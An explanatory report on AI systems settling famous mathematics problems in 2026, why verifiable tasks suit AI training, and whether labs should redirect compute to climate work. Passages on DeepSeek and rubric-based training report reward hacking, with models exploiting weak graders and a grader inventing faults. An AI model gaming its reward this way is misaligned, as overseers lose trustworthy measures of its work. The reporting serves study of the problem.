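# Redirecting AI from Hard Puzzles to Urgent Problems: Climate Change and the Incentives Behind Problem Choice

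## What does it mean to redirect AI from hard puzzles to urgent problems?

Redirecting AI means moving the money, computing power and skilled people behind it from famous intellectual puzzles to problems that people need solved soon, above all climate change and disease. In the second half of 2026, AI systems settled several of the best-known open questions in mathematics. Critics, including mathematicians, asked why the companies behind those systems were not putting the same effort into medicine or the environment.

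In this report, an AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Compute is the computing power a lab uses to train or run its models, and the money that power costs. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The word also covers a famous problem used to test ability. Work on climate change divides into mitigation, which means cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and adaptation, which means coping with the warming that happens anyway.

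### The Navier-Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem. The Navier-Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids, and engineers and forecasters use them for aircraft design and weather prediction. The equations describe a fluid as a continuous substance rather than as individual molecules. For about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether this description can fail, with a fluid that starts out moving smoothly reaching unlimited speed at some point in space within a finite time. They call such a failure a singularity, or blow-up, and viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, works against it. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

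According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), blow-up can happen in a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth external force. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches, spinning faster without limit while its total energy stays finite. The hard part was making several terms in the equations grow without bound yet cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. In *Headlines and inside stories* (2026), the climate scientist Tapio Schneider points out that nothing becomes infinite in a real fluid, and that the equation stops being valid once the energy concentrates at very small scales. He also noted, on 24 September, that the version of the problem without an external force was still open.

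OpenAI began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It set groups of AI agents, programs that run on a language model and can execute code and message one another, to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others. Some groups looked for a proof that Navier-Stokes solutions always stay smooth, others for a breakdown. Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, taking about 50 hours to find a blow-up in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier-Stokes and gave them the Euler result. The group that succeeded had roughly 10,000 agents running at once and reached the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, needed 17 more hours to write out and verify the proof in Lean,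 a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the agents' strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Spain who had learned to build singularities by combining an infinite cascade of well-behaved solutions. By 2023 they could do this for the Euler equations, but only with a messy external force, and the prize problem required a smooth one. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent most of a year extending the same work with AI models from both companies. Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it had learned about from them. OpenAI says it saw none of their work before they published it, and it recognises their priority on one version of the Euler problem.

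OpenAI's written account confirms the 88 hours but gives no dollar figure. The $15 million figure comes from software developer Simon Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). He multiplied the 300 billion tokens (small chunks of text) that the agents produced by the public price of GPT-6 Astra, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run. That total covers every problem the agents attempted. Navier-Stokes accounted for about 130 billion tokens, or $6.5 million at the same price. This roughly matches the estimate of OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, who told Quanta Magazine that the compute cost several million dollars, and the "millions of dollars" that executives mentioned on a call with reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI's Noam Brown told The New York Times' *OpenAI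 says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* that it was a "very expensive process", and added that such costs tend to fall.

By any of these estimates, OpenAI spent more than the prize is worth, and it does not intend to claim the prize. OpenAI says it released the result to report its models' progress. Sam Altman, its chief executive, gave a simpler motive after the rumours about Anthropic's models: "We were curious if ours could do it too." Navier-Stokes was in this sense a demonstration problem, a well-known hard problem that a lab solves largely to show what its system can do. The critics would prefer that labs work on applied problems, which people want solved for a practical effect, such as a cheaper battery or a better flood forecast.

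### October and November

OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 6 October, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, October 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster closed the gap that Schneider had noted. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) records their proof that Navier-Stokes solutions can blow up with no external force. They produced the proof with heavy use of AI and checked it in Lean. Tao describes the general strategy as clear and the write-up as unfinished.

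Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a bigger result the same day, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof exists only as Lean code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that it is 17 million lines long and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several proof-checking programs.

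### The demand

At the start of October, a mathematician wrote on the social network Mastodon, "Get all this compute to solve problems in medicine or the environment", and called that the real challenge, adding that it mattered less whether an idealised equation fails to match reality, since experts had suspected as much and nobody uses the failure in practice. The mathematician also borrowed a phrase from Matt Parker, a writer and performer of popular mathematics, who had called the race between the companies an "appendage measuring competition". In *Why are we even doing all this?*, the particle physicist Rikab Gambhir (2026) mocks the October manuscripts as "a marketing gimmick to raise hype for an IPO" (a company's first sale of shares to the public).

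Vadim Lebovici made his appeal in August, before the Navier-Stokes news, and addressed it to his fellow mathematicians. *How dare you?* (Lebovici, 2026) takes the form of a mock mathematics paper whose opening theorems are findings of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel. In the main theorem, Lebovici asserts that after some number N of deaths from ecological disaster, mathematicians will "stop wondering if using AI will help them solve Erdös problems" and turn to political action. (Paul Erdős left behind a long list of open questions.) He then asks his readers what their own value of N is, and asks those with permanent posts who have not yet reached it what their excuse is. He calls it "irresponsible and immoral" to help compile the collections of problems that technology companies use to develop their algorithms.

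His sense of urgency rests on how fast emissions must fall. To keep warming below 2°C, he writes, the world must divide its emissions by two or three before 2050. He converts this to a fall of roughly 5% a year, which would mean repeating the drop during the Covid crisis every year. The 5% figure is slightly too high, though this hardly weakens his point. Dividing emissions by two or three over 24 years takes an annual cut of about 3% to 4.5%.

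Lebovici, though, wants to redirect mathematicians, and does not ask anyone to aim AI at the climate. He regards generative AI as an ecological disaster in itself. The 25 Fields Medalists who signed the declaration in Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, objected instead that using mathematical problems as a benchmark harms mathematics.

"Puzzle" is also the critics' term. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says the Millennium problems are nothing like "fiendish crosswords", because the ideas needed to solve them typically prove useful far beyond the original question. Anyone comparing the value of a theorem with that of a flood forecast should count that benefit, even if it comes late and nobody can predict where.

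### Three claims in one

The proposal to "use the compute for the climate instead" combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that money and talent should move to climate work, that AI's ability to solve hard puzzles would carry over, and that the climate problem would then be solved.

A critic who wants resources such as money and talent redirected has to show that they can move, that they are large enough to matter where they arrive, and that they would do more good there. Compute can clearly move, at least between similar problems, since OpenAI reassigned thousands of agents within days, but a number theorist will not retrain that fast. Several million dollars is a lot to spend on one theorem but very little to spend on an energy system, so the case has to rest on everything the labs spend and build. It also depends on what the labs would do if they gave up demonstration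 problems in mathematics, since they might just pick other demonstrations.

The claim about ability concerns transfer, the degree to which skill gained on one kind of task improves performance on another. Proving even a very hard theorem is poor evidence of transfer. Better evidence would be a record of the same models' work on applied problems, with results measured in a laboratory, on a power grid or against the weather. People easily confuse transfer with the usefulness of the theorem itself. Quanta Magazine says that results on fluid singularities have no immediate practical consequences, which is a reason to doubt that the theorem will help forecasters. The system that found the proof might still be able to design a good catalyst, which only trials on catalysts can establish.

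The last claim, that the urgent problem would yield, depends on what is preventing a solution, so evidence about AI can do little to settle it. If emissions stay high because an invention is missing, such as a cheap way to make cement without releasing carbon dioxide, then an AI that invents well could make a large difference. It would help much less if the technology already exists and countries do not build it because of its price, permits or voters. The same goes for adaptation, where a flood forecast saves lives only if it reaches people who are able to leave.

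Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. Lebovici wants talent to move but has no faith in AI. A lab could act on the claim about money by donating to a vaccine programme, without using AI. It is also quite possible that AI will excel at battery chemistry but emissions will barely fall.

### The moon and the ghetto

Americans had much the same argument about the Apollo programme. On the day before the launch of Apollo 11 in July 1969, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led 25 poor families to the Kennedy Space Center to protest against the country's priorities. Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon* describes his meeting there with Thomas Paine, the head of NASA. Abernathy said the money would do more good feeding people. Paine replied that poverty "makes the Apollo program look like child's play", and that he would not push the launch button if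 holding back would solve the problems Abernathy described.

Paine granted that poverty mattered more but denied that the money or the rockets would cure it. Sylvia Drew Ivie, in 1969 a lawyer with the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, disagreed then and still did fifty years later. She thought the country had enough money to do both but lacked the desire. Abernathy had a stronger case on money than critics of spending on a single proof have now, because Apollo cost $25.4 billion in 1973 dollars, more than a thousand times the highest estimate for the Navier-Stokes effort. By early 1972 President Nixon was using the comparison himself to complain about commuting, and Time called it a national cliché.

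In *The moon and the ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson took the cliché seriously and asked why a country that could reach the moon could not fix its slums. Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, accepts that money is part of the answer, since drug companies neglect some tropical diseases because the patients are poor. But many needs go unmet even though meeting them would make someone rich, and within medicine, researchers found cures for Hodgkin's lymphoma but not for breast cancer.

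Nelson argues that know-how advances quickly where people can try out a well-defined change, get a clear and reliable result, and repeat it somewhere else. Lime juice prevented scurvy long before anyone had heard of vitamins, and ships' crews could use the discovery because lime juice is a definite substance that a person can hardly take wrongly. The effects of a teaching method, by contrast, depend on the teacher, the other children and life at home, and may take years to appear. Nobody can specify exactly what another school should copy. Nelson calls such know-how tacit and social, and he thinks its slow progress has little to do with the quality of the researchers. He thinks spending heavily on improving practice is unlikely to succeed where understanding is weak, because the science has to come first and may take a long time.

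Mathematics meets Nelson's conditions about as well as any field could, because a computer can check a finished proof. Climate change is harder to classify, because some parts of it meet his conditions better than others. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, Nelson (2011) names global warming as a prime example of a challenge that badly needs new technology and has struggled to get it. A laboratory can build a battery cell, charge and drain it a thousand times and compare it with the previous design, so batteries are closer to lime juice than to classroom teaching. Persuading a town to accept a new power line seems much more like teaching.

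## Why did AI succeed at mathematics first?

AI succeeded at mathematics early mainly because a computer can check the answers. Nelson's point about clear results also applies to training a machine, because training consists of an enormous number of trials. But mathematics came first only for general AI models, the large models that labs train for many tasks. DeepMind's specialised programs had already beaten a world champion at the board game Go in 2016 and predicted the shapes of proteins in 2020.

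### Training on answers that a program can check

A language model first learns to predict text, which gives it broad but unreliable mathematical knowledge. Much of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek described the method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

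DeepSeek's model wrote 16 answers to each question. It put each final result in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, the system ran the code on test cases. Nobody gave the model worked examples at this stage or graded its reasoning. The algorithm then gave each answer a value, A, relative to the whole group:

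A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the answer's score, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 scores. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the model gets 4 of the 16 right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those values. If all 16 are wrong, their scores are the same and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore needs problems that the model can solve some of the time, and mathematics has plenty at every level from school exercises to research.

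Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a US school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%, well above the human competitors' average.

DeepSeek did not use a second neural network as the judge for these problems, because a model in training tends to exploit its judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. The company also did little of this training on software engineering, because each check took too long, and the finished model was not much better at such work than its predecessor. For tasks such as writing, which have no dependable rule for scoring answers, DeepSeek called scaling up the method "an open challenge".

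### What Lean checks

Rewarding correct final answers has limits even in mathematics. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and that many theorems have no final number to check.

A proof checker such as Lean deals with both difficulties because it checks the reasoning itself and doesn't require a numerical answer. Helper programs called tactics fill in routine steps, but a small core program, the kernel, checks whatever they produce. According to Lean's reference manual, a bug in a tactic cannot make the system accept a false proof. The underlying rules are also simple enough for other people to write their own checkers.

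*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned by attempting proofs and having Lean check them. Few problems existed in Lean's language, so a language model translated about a million from ordinary language, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains. This produced some 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia. A mistranslated problem did little harm, because it was still a definite statement to prove or disprove. For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated millions of variants and trained on them.

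AlphaProof, together with a separate geometry program, scored the equivalent of a silver medal at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, although it needed days of computation. By April 2026, two Lean-based systems had solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement typed into it, which may not be the statement that matters. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, examines the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. According to a passage from the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, 290 results have Lean code, but in around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture,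 open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything. Lean has also had a bug in its kernel, the only part where a bug could let a false proof through, so important results are worth rechecking with other programs. Even so, the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code.

Lean also doesn't assess whether a theorem is worth proving. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich notes in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

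Until recently, writing a proof in Lean was too slow for most research. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a blog post, cites an old rule of thumb that each page of an undergraduate textbook takes forty hours. If a research page takes 20 times as much effort, which is the post's guess, OpenAI's 166-page Navier-Stokes paper would have taken 132,800 hours of human work. OpenAI's model took 17 hours. Hours of human labour are not equivalent to hours on a large computer system, but the saving is huge on any reasonable assumption. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own results.

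### Mathematics as a yardstick

The properties that help with training also make mathematics convenient for measuring progress. In *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, an April 2026 episode of the OpenAI Podcast, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said that mathematical questions are unambiguous and that everyone can agree on whether an answer is correct. He said mathematics also tests whether a model can think consistently for a long time, because a single mistake invalidates an entire argument. He hopes this ability will carry over to other fields.

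Bubeck added that checking gets harder at research level. His colleague Ernest Ryu said on the same podcast that mathematicians can need years to verify a 300-page proof, and that journals sometimes publish proofs with fatal errors. Competition problems are easy to mark because somebody already knows the answers. Research mathematics had no known answers to check against, so it became a convenient test of AI only once AI could write the Lean code as well as the proof.

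### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei turned the importance of checking into a general rule in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. He starts by noting that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve, but anyone can check the solution quickly. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. It takes seconds to propose that people should eat only bison and broccoli, but years to find out whether the diet is good for them.

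Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to the task's verifiability, meaning how quickly, cheaply and reliably someone can check a proposed answer. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability down into five properties:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Fast to verify:** a check takes a few seconds.
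- **Scalable to verify:** a system can check many solutions at the same time.
- **Low noise:** the result of the check closely matches the real quality of the solution.
- **Continuous reward:** the check can rank solutions from better to worse, and does not just pass or fail them.

As evidence, Wei says that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he notes, a benchmark that was hard to check would struggle to become popular, so there are few failures on such benchmarks to compare with the successes. He argues more convincingly that fast and accurate checks let a model take many training steps and learn a lot from each one, which fits DeepSeek's trouble with software engineering. "Proportional" is best read loosely, since verifiability has no unit of measurement.

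Wei also argues that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. An answer key does this for a competition problem, and a good set of test cases does it for a program. Lean, which does it for proofs, took much longer to build. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, released it in 2013, and mathematicians and volunteers then built Mathlib, a shared library of checked definitions and theorems that later proofs can use. The Simons Foundation describes a two-week workshop in June 2025 where 57 early-career researchers worked on Lean proofs, including one of the prime number theorem. Donors paid for much of the work, including $20 million for a centre at Carnegie Mellon University in 2021. Lean was meant to help mathematicians trust one another's results, and AI labs later found that it suited their training methods very well.

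### Hassabis's three tests

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Google's James Manyika in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026) that he chooses problems by asking whether they amount to a search through a vast number of combinations, whether there is enough data or a simulator for a model to learn from, and whether there is a clear objective to maximise or minimise. An average protein, for example, could fold into roughly 10^300 shapes, too many to try one by one, so a program has to learn which ones are plausible. Theorem proving meets all three criteria. The possible sequences of proof steps are the combinations, Lean serves as the simulator, and the objective is a complete proof.

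The test about data covers a case that Wei's law leaves out, in which AI learns from problems people have already solved. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out, so it didn't need a fast way to check each new guess.

Hassabis also wants the answer to matter, and looks for "root node" problems, whose solutions open up new branches of research. His examples are protein folding, fusion energy, weather, materials and fundamental mathematics, so he evidently does not consider mathematics a distraction from useful work.

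### Four tasks compared

Wei's properties can also help compare mathematics with climate work. The scores below are rough judgements, not Wei's own, and run from 0 (the task lacks the property) to 2 (the task fully has it).

| Task | Objective truth | Fast | Scalable | Low noise | Continuous reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem in Lean | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
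| Scheduling power plants on a grid | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Finding a material that captures carbon dioxide | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Designing a carbon price that survives two elections | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The theorem loses a point only because a proof either passes or fails, with no score in between. Wei suggests averaging the results of many attempts as a partial remedy. Very long proofs take more than a few seconds to check, but most of the proofs used in training are short and can be checked within that time.

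Grid scheduling means deciding which power plants run in each hour so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost. The grid operator's rules define a good schedule, a computer can test thousands of schedules at once, and schedules can be ranked by cost. The noise comes from the forecasts, because a schedule that looks cheap can turn out badly if the wind drops. The task also suits Hassabis's first test. If 100 plants can each be on or off in any of 24 hours, there are 2^2400 possible schedules, or about 10^722. Grid scheduling has not produced headlines like those about Navier-Stokes, partly because operators have used optimisation software for decades and have already made many of the easy savings. A high score means that AI is easy to train on a task, but it doesn't measure how much room is left for improvement.

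Chemists can easily rank materials by how much carbon dioxide they absorb, but they also care about price, the energy needed to release the gas and how many cycles a material survives. They may disagree about how to weigh these, so the problem gets only one point for objective truth. The scores for speed, scale and noise are middling because chemists have to choose between two kinds of check. A simulation can screen many candidates quickly but may be wrong about how a material behaves in damp exhaust gas, or whether anyone can make it. A laboratory test is more accurate, but it takes days or longer and needs equipment and staff for every sample.

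The carbon price does worst. It is easy to check whether a law is still in force after two elections, but people disagree about what a good carbon price would be, and a very low one might survive because nobody notices it. A single trial could take eight years, and a government can't realistically test a thousand versions at once. The result would also be noisy, because a recession or a scandal can bring down a government and its climate policy, however well designed the tax is. Researchers could, however, rank the laws that have existed by price and by how long they lasted, which would provide some continuous reward.

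The carbon price's total score makes it look better than it is, because a design that is easy to rank is still useless for training if each result takes eight years to arrive. It also does badly on Hassabis's tests, because there are many possible designs but few past cases to learn from, no reliable simulator of voters, and no single quantity that everyone wants to maximise. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis named another weakness that matters for policy. According to NDTV, he said AI systems could handle short-term tasks but could not yet form coherent strategies that span years, as people can.

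### Training without an exact checker

Wei's law predicts that training will be harder where checking is harder, not that it will be impossible. Several groups have tried training models in such areas, with mixed results.

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs in ordinary language, without Lean. Mathematicians first graded sample proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a grading model learned to predict those grades and list the faults in each proof. The grading model could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade but inventing the faults, so the researchers trained another model to check that the faults were real. They then trained a proof-writing model on the grading model's scores and rewarded it for assessing its own proofs accurately. With a lot of computing time, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, as marked by human experts. The best human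 score was 90.

AI can learn to write proofs without a formal checker, but experts in mathematics agree on what a correct proof is, so a grader only has to learn their standard.

To train models in medicine and science, researchers often use a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain. A grading model ticks off the items, and the share it ticks, weighted by importance, becomes the reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models this way, with either a weaker grader or a stronger one. Three leading AI models then re-marked the answers. With the weaker grader, the share of newly earned points that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine, and from 63% to 75% in science. Typically, the weaker grader had given credit for an answer that met only half of a requirement or merely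 touched on the right topic.

Training with the stronger grader worked much better. The rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow, and the model kept improving on a separate medical test, HealthBench. The model trained with the weaker grader peaked early on that test and then lost a quarter of its gain. A good grader can therefore produce real improvement without an exact check. However, when AI judges compared answers without seeing the rubric, they preferred those from before the training, even though the strong grader had been used. After training, the model's answers included more of the items listed in the rubric but were less accurate and less concise.

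Combining exact checks with a model's judgement seems to help. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) splits each rubric into items that a program can check exactly and items that a model must judge. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which exact rewards for closed problems and rubric rewards for open ones worked better together than either did alone.

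These results disprove the idea that AI can learn only what a program can mark exactly. They fit Wei's looser claim quite well, since the less reliable grader produced more false progress. But all of these graders judge text. A rubric could reward a convincing plan for a new capture material, but a chemist would still have to make the material and pass gas through it to find out whether it works. Similarly, if a panel of economists marked draft carbon taxes, a model could learn to write taxes that the economists rate highly but that voters would repeal.

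## What decides which problems AI labs and researchers work on?

A grid schedule is about as easy to check as a mathematical proof, yet the labs spent September 2026 competing on mathematics. Part of the reason is what a lab or researcher gains by solving a particular problem. Most of the labs' choices have both a cynical and an innocent explanation, and the public evidence is not always enough to distinguish between them.

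### Publicity and share sales

OpenAI and Anthropic both needed to impress investors in 2026. In August, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Face Climate Questions Ahead of Potential IPOs* (2026) reported that both were preparing to sell shares to the public, after startups like them had reached valuations close to a trillion dollars. Anthropic filed on 26 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk…* (2026).

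A famous proof is cheap advertising for companies of this size. The highest public estimate of what the whole Navier-Stokes effort cost is less than $20 million, which is 0.002% of a trillion dollars. If the news raised OpenAI's value by even that much, its shareholders came out ahead.

On 1 August, OpenAI announced that its models had solved ten long-open problems for roughly $2,000 of tokens apiece. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Collas (2026) writes that what $2,000 buys "is not a theorem; it is evidence of capability", and that the company producing the evidence is also selling the capability. He invokes Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. He also asks how many problems the models attempted, because the price covers neither the failures nor the cost of developing the model. For the October manuscripts,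 Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) puts the number of problems given to the model at about 4,000. The model solved or made some progress on 372 of them, or about 9%.

The innocent explanation for why labs work on open problems is that they have to show what their models can do, and open problems are a fairly honest way to do it. The answers can't already be in the training data, and outsiders can check a proof without asking the company for access. Collas considers this ease of checking an advantage that mathematics has over every other field. He grants that OpenAI published the August results properly, with Lean certificates and no claim of human authorship.

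A rumour about a rival, not the timing of the share sale, set off the Navier-Stokes run. But a company planning a share sale has more reason to act on such rumours, so the timing doesn't settle whether the October papers were marketing. Gambhir's charge that they were is plausible, although it is satirical and comes without evidence.

Investors seem to care less about the climate. Bloomberg noted that neither company had disclosed its greenhouse gas emissions, pledged to reach net zero or published a sustainability report, though Anthropic had joined Frontier, a carbon-removal coalition. Even ExxonMobil has published sustainability reports for years. If a lab chose carbon capture for its next demonstration, it would be trying to impress investors who have not been asking about the subject.

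### Competition over benchmarks

Developers usually announce a new model with a blog post that lists its benchmark scores. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) studied which scores 11 leading developers chose to advertise. They recorded by hand all 231 benchmarks they found in the announcements of 139 models released in 2025. They sorted the benchmarks by what each one's creators said it measured, because model developers describe the same benchmark in different ways.

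The developers mostly reported different benchmarks. Only one developer reported a score for 146 of the 231 benchmarks (63%), and 89 were reported for only one model. Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 54% of the announcements that used it presented it as a programming test, and Elon Musk's company xAI at one point listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

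The benchmarks that developers had in common were largely mathematical. The most popular, included in 47% of the announcements, was the 2025 edition of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the school competition that DeepSeek also used. The study counts 10 of the 15 most popular benchmarks as testing mathematics at least in part, but the correct count is nine, because GPQA Diamond consists of questions in chemistry, physics and biology. Some general-knowledge benchmarks also emphasize mathematics, which makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields.

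Developers also increasingly help to create the benchmarks they use to test their own models. They reported scores on 36 such benchmarks, more than half of which dated from 2025. Criticism does little to displace a popular benchmark. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark came after the report.

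Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks now serve less as measuring instruments than as "flexible narrative devices" for telling the market a story of progress. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, call the wider problem a "goal lottery", in which luck or incentives lead a field to adopt goals that have too little merit of their own. Their examples include the pursuit of top benchmark scores, which they think persists because it brings reputation and money, even though the scores are a poor guide to how a model performs in real use.

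This is partly because developers keep needing new test questions. Models soon reach the top of any fixed test, and they may have seen its questions during training. A mathematics competition supplies new questions and answers every year for free. The study covers only one year of what developers advertise, which may differ from what they train for. One author assigned the categories, though the others reviewed them. Bohacek used to work for Google DeepMind, one of the 11 developers.

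Mathematicians have tried to set a better test themselves. In February 2026 a group of them released First Proof, ten questions from their own research that they had solved but not yet published, and gave the AI companies about a week. Kolda, who contributed one of the questions, reports in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that the two commercial systems the group tried solved two of the ten. OpenAI also entered, and acknowledged that its staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, which the rules forbade. The scores are long out of date, but AI companies are still tempted to help their own models.

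### Hiring, customers and automated AI research

Recruiting is the motive with the least public evidence. A lab that solves famous problems presumably finds it easier to hire people who care about them, but the size of the effect is unknown. The labs already employ mathematicians, including Alpöge at Anthropic and a mathematics group at OpenAI. The choice of problems may therefore reflect what the staff enjoy and which problems they know are famous, rather than any strategy, and a lab staffed by hydrologists might have chosen to work on floods.

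Paying customers lead the labs away from famous puzzles, though not obviously towards the climate. Baack and colleagues found that over the course of 2025, the labs' announcements featured tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning less often. Tests of "agentic" work, in which a model plans a task and operates other software, became more common. Businesses would pay an AI agent to do that kind of work. All 12 strategic planning benchmarks in the data dated from that year. A few tests of health knowledge also appeared.

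OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence by its ability to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that this definition reduces complex questions about society and science to money. In the labs' defence, a price is a fairly good sign that somebody wants something done. But prices are a much worse guide to the value of cutting emissions, because most of the people who benefit are not the ones paying, and many are not born yet.

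The labs also want AI to do AI research. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Mathematics is useful practice in sustained reasoning for a lab with such a plan. The first lab to automate its own research would also pull ahead of its rivals, as a cynic will point out. A more generous explanation is the mission Hassabis long gave for DeepMind, to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. If he is right, a lab that works directly on the climate today may be taking the slower route. The argument depends heavily on whether progress in AI transfers to problems like climate change, and on how much harm the delay does.

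### The Fields Medalists' declaration

Some of the harm from the labs' choices falls on mathematicians. On 11 September, three days after the Navier-Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published their declaration. Tao, one of the signatories, regretted that they had not had time to consult more widely. By 16 September, more than 7,200 people had signed it.

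The signatories argue that labs and mathematicians want different things from the same problem. A lab wants the answer to show what its model can do. Mathematicians use famous problems as "landmarks and lighthouses", and value them for what people learn while trying to solve them. In the past, a solution was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the argument, ideally until a graduate student could learn it from a textbook. Supervisors likewise give students problems mainly to develop their skills. The signatories fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". They add that labs rush to announce results without writing them up properly or citing the people whose work they used.

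In a Mastodon post on the day of the Navier-Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) described another harm. AI has evened out the differences in difficulty that used to help mathematicians find promising new problems, and because the labs don't publish their failures, nobody can see what the new limits are. Good problems have become the scarce resource. A rumour that somebody is working on one can draw a massive AI effort to it before the original project has had time to develop. Mathematicians now have a reason to keep their best ideas to themselves, and doing so would reverse centuries of open science.

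Three days earlier, Tao (2026) had proposed a different contest, in which AI companies would compete to be the first to announce a new mathematical insight. The idea is attractive, but a judge would have to decide what counts as an insight, which Lean can't do.

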